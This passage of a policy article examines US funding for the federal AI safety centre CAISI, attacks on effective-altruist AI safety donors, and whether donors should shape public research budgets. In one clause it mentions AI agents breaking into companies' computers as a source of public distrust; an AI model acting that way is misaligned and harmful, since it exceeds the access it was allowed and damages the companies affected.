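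- A temporary measure keeps agencies running until 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled in November.

If CAISI gets its increase, the money may come from other parts of NIST. The president's request and the House bill would both cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, and the House bill gives them slightly less than the president requested.

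A separate bill could make CAISI more secure. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Appropriators would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum. Roll Call mentions no member who argued that philanthropists were already paying for the work.

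### The attacks on the donors

Lawmakers had been much warier of the field a few years earlier. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new AI Safety Institute. They complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another and didn't revise their work in response to outside experts. They asked how NIST would choose grant recipients and wanted it to hold them to the same scientific standards as other federal research.

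Politico reported that NIST was planning to work with RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This made the dispute partly about the donors, although the lawmakers themselves objected to the quality of the research and how NIST would award the money. NIST said it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision.

The lawmakers' concern was reasonable. When one funder supports much of a small field, the same people may write the papers, review them and depend on that funder for their next grant. A public agency that relied on those reviewers would copy the donor's judgement without knowing whether it was any good. Open competition and reviewers from other fields reduce this risk.

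In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broader accusation that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology industry culture. Weiss-Blatt had identified hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Together they had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest funder.

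In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding that put the total at nearly $3 billion. An increase of that size is plausible, since the funders' own digest includes a forecast of about $1.8 billion of giving in 2026 alone.

The Bull Moose Project, another critic, gives a much higher figure. According to the New York Post article, it claims that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion is hard to reconcile with estimates of AI safety funding, which total only about $2.4 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined and were far smaller in earlier years. The larger figure may include the donors' gifts to other causes, such as global health.

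The critics are right that a few people provide most of the money, but it is much harder to show that this money created the public's distrust of AI. People can also distrust AI because they fear for their jobs, or because AI agents have broken into companies' computers. The funding totals don't help separate these explanations, because they include technical research that most of the public has never heard of. A better test would be whether people who saw the groups' campaigns became more worried than similar people who did not.

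#### How the funders have replied

Open Philanthropy rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The foundation described the work it supported as nonpartisan.

This answers the charge that the donors oppose technology, but not the complaint that one foundation has too much influence. Coefficient Giving partly agrees with that complaint and has publicly asked other donors to enter the field, which would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving's judgement. But more donors would not satisfy a critic who objects to the whole movement, especially if most of the new ones came from Anthropic.

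The critics have interests too. Sacks was a technology investor before he entered government, and Build American AI's backers include people who would benefit from lighter regulation. That is a reason to check their figures, some of which are accurate.

### Has the criticism cost AI safety any public money?

There is no known case in which attacks on AI safety donors led a government to cut a research budget. The closest candidates are American:

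| Criticism | What happened to the public budget |
|---|---|
| House Science Committee leaders' letter, December 2023 | Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million three months later |
| Sacks's accusation, November 2025 | Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million in January 2026, and the administration then asked for $17 million more |

The criticism could still have kept the budgets smaller than they would otherwise have been. Congress has not raised the $10 million limit since 2024, while philanthropic funding has grown several times over. But Congress was also trying to limit NIST's spending during this period, and Obernolte's explanation for withdrawing the $100 million amendment had nothing to do with donors.

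Critics of the old approach to AI safety have had more success changing CAISI's name and purpose. In June 2025 the administration removed the word "safety" from its name and gave it more responsibility for American competitiveness. This may have helped its budget, because an official who dislikes AI safety donors can support testing Chinese models for vulnerabilities without appearing to agree with the donors. But it also makes the budget a poorer measure of public support for AI safety, since some of the new money would pay for work the donors never had in mind.

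The administration's complaint about climate teaching materials shows how an attack on a public research budget might work. Officials picked an unpopular use of NIST's money and used it to justify a large cut to the agency, which Congress refused. That complaint was about a subject, not donors, but a future administration could use a similar tactic by describing AI safety grants as part of a billionaire's campaign. Congress might be less willing to defend a small centre than an agency with projects across the country.

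Suspicion of the donors could also affect individual grants without changing any budget. The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would make federal grants subject to approval by senior political appointees. A Senate stopgap bill in August would have blocked the rule until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Collins worried that the rule could politicise grants, while the Republican senator John Kennedy defended the president's authority to review them. If the rule takes effect, an appointee who distrusts Coefficient Giving could reject grants to researchers it has supported.

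### Should donors choose what the public pays for?

Some people object to donors' influence even when it brings in public money. A billionaire who pays for early research and for training experts, then funds a campaign for a government programme, has had far more say over public research than an ordinary voter, who may end up paying for the donor's priorities.

The complaint predates the current argument about AI. *Billionaires with big ideas are privatizing American science* describes scientists who feared that rich patrons were neglecting basic research in favour of popular subjects such as space exploration. The patrons replied that they were willing to take risks that governments could not or would not. Editorials in the *Nature* journals welcomed the extra money but expressed concern about its effects.

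The usual reply is that legislators still set the budget. Congress chose how much CAISI could spend, and it can give the centre nothing if it dislikes the donors' ideas. NSF likewise kept Open Philanthropy out of decisions about individual awards in their joint programme. Private groups of every kind ask for public money, and it would be odd to let software companies but not charities lobby for NIST's budget.

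This reply is strong for a budget that Congress debates openly but weaker for choices that few people notice. A sentence in a committee report can redirect money without a separate vote, and Hegde said he didn't think most people were aware of how these soft earmarks influence research funding. Legislators also depend on experts to tell them which problems matter. If donors have paid most of the experts in a field, a legislator who is free to decide can still hear mainly one side.

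Better disclosure would help with both problems. Advocacy groups could name their main donors when they ask for an appropriation, and expert witnesses could say who funds their research. Agencies could publish how they chose both the subjects and the winners of shared programmes. Legislators would then be better able to judge the advice they receive, though donors could still influence policy.

Cutting public research would give companies and donors more influence over the field. Obernolte told the House Science Committee that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, and the committee voted 29–0 for a bill to give academics access to computing power and data. CAISI's $10 million is less than 1% of what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety this year, so people who don't want billionaires to set the field's priorities have a good reason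 to support a larger public budget.
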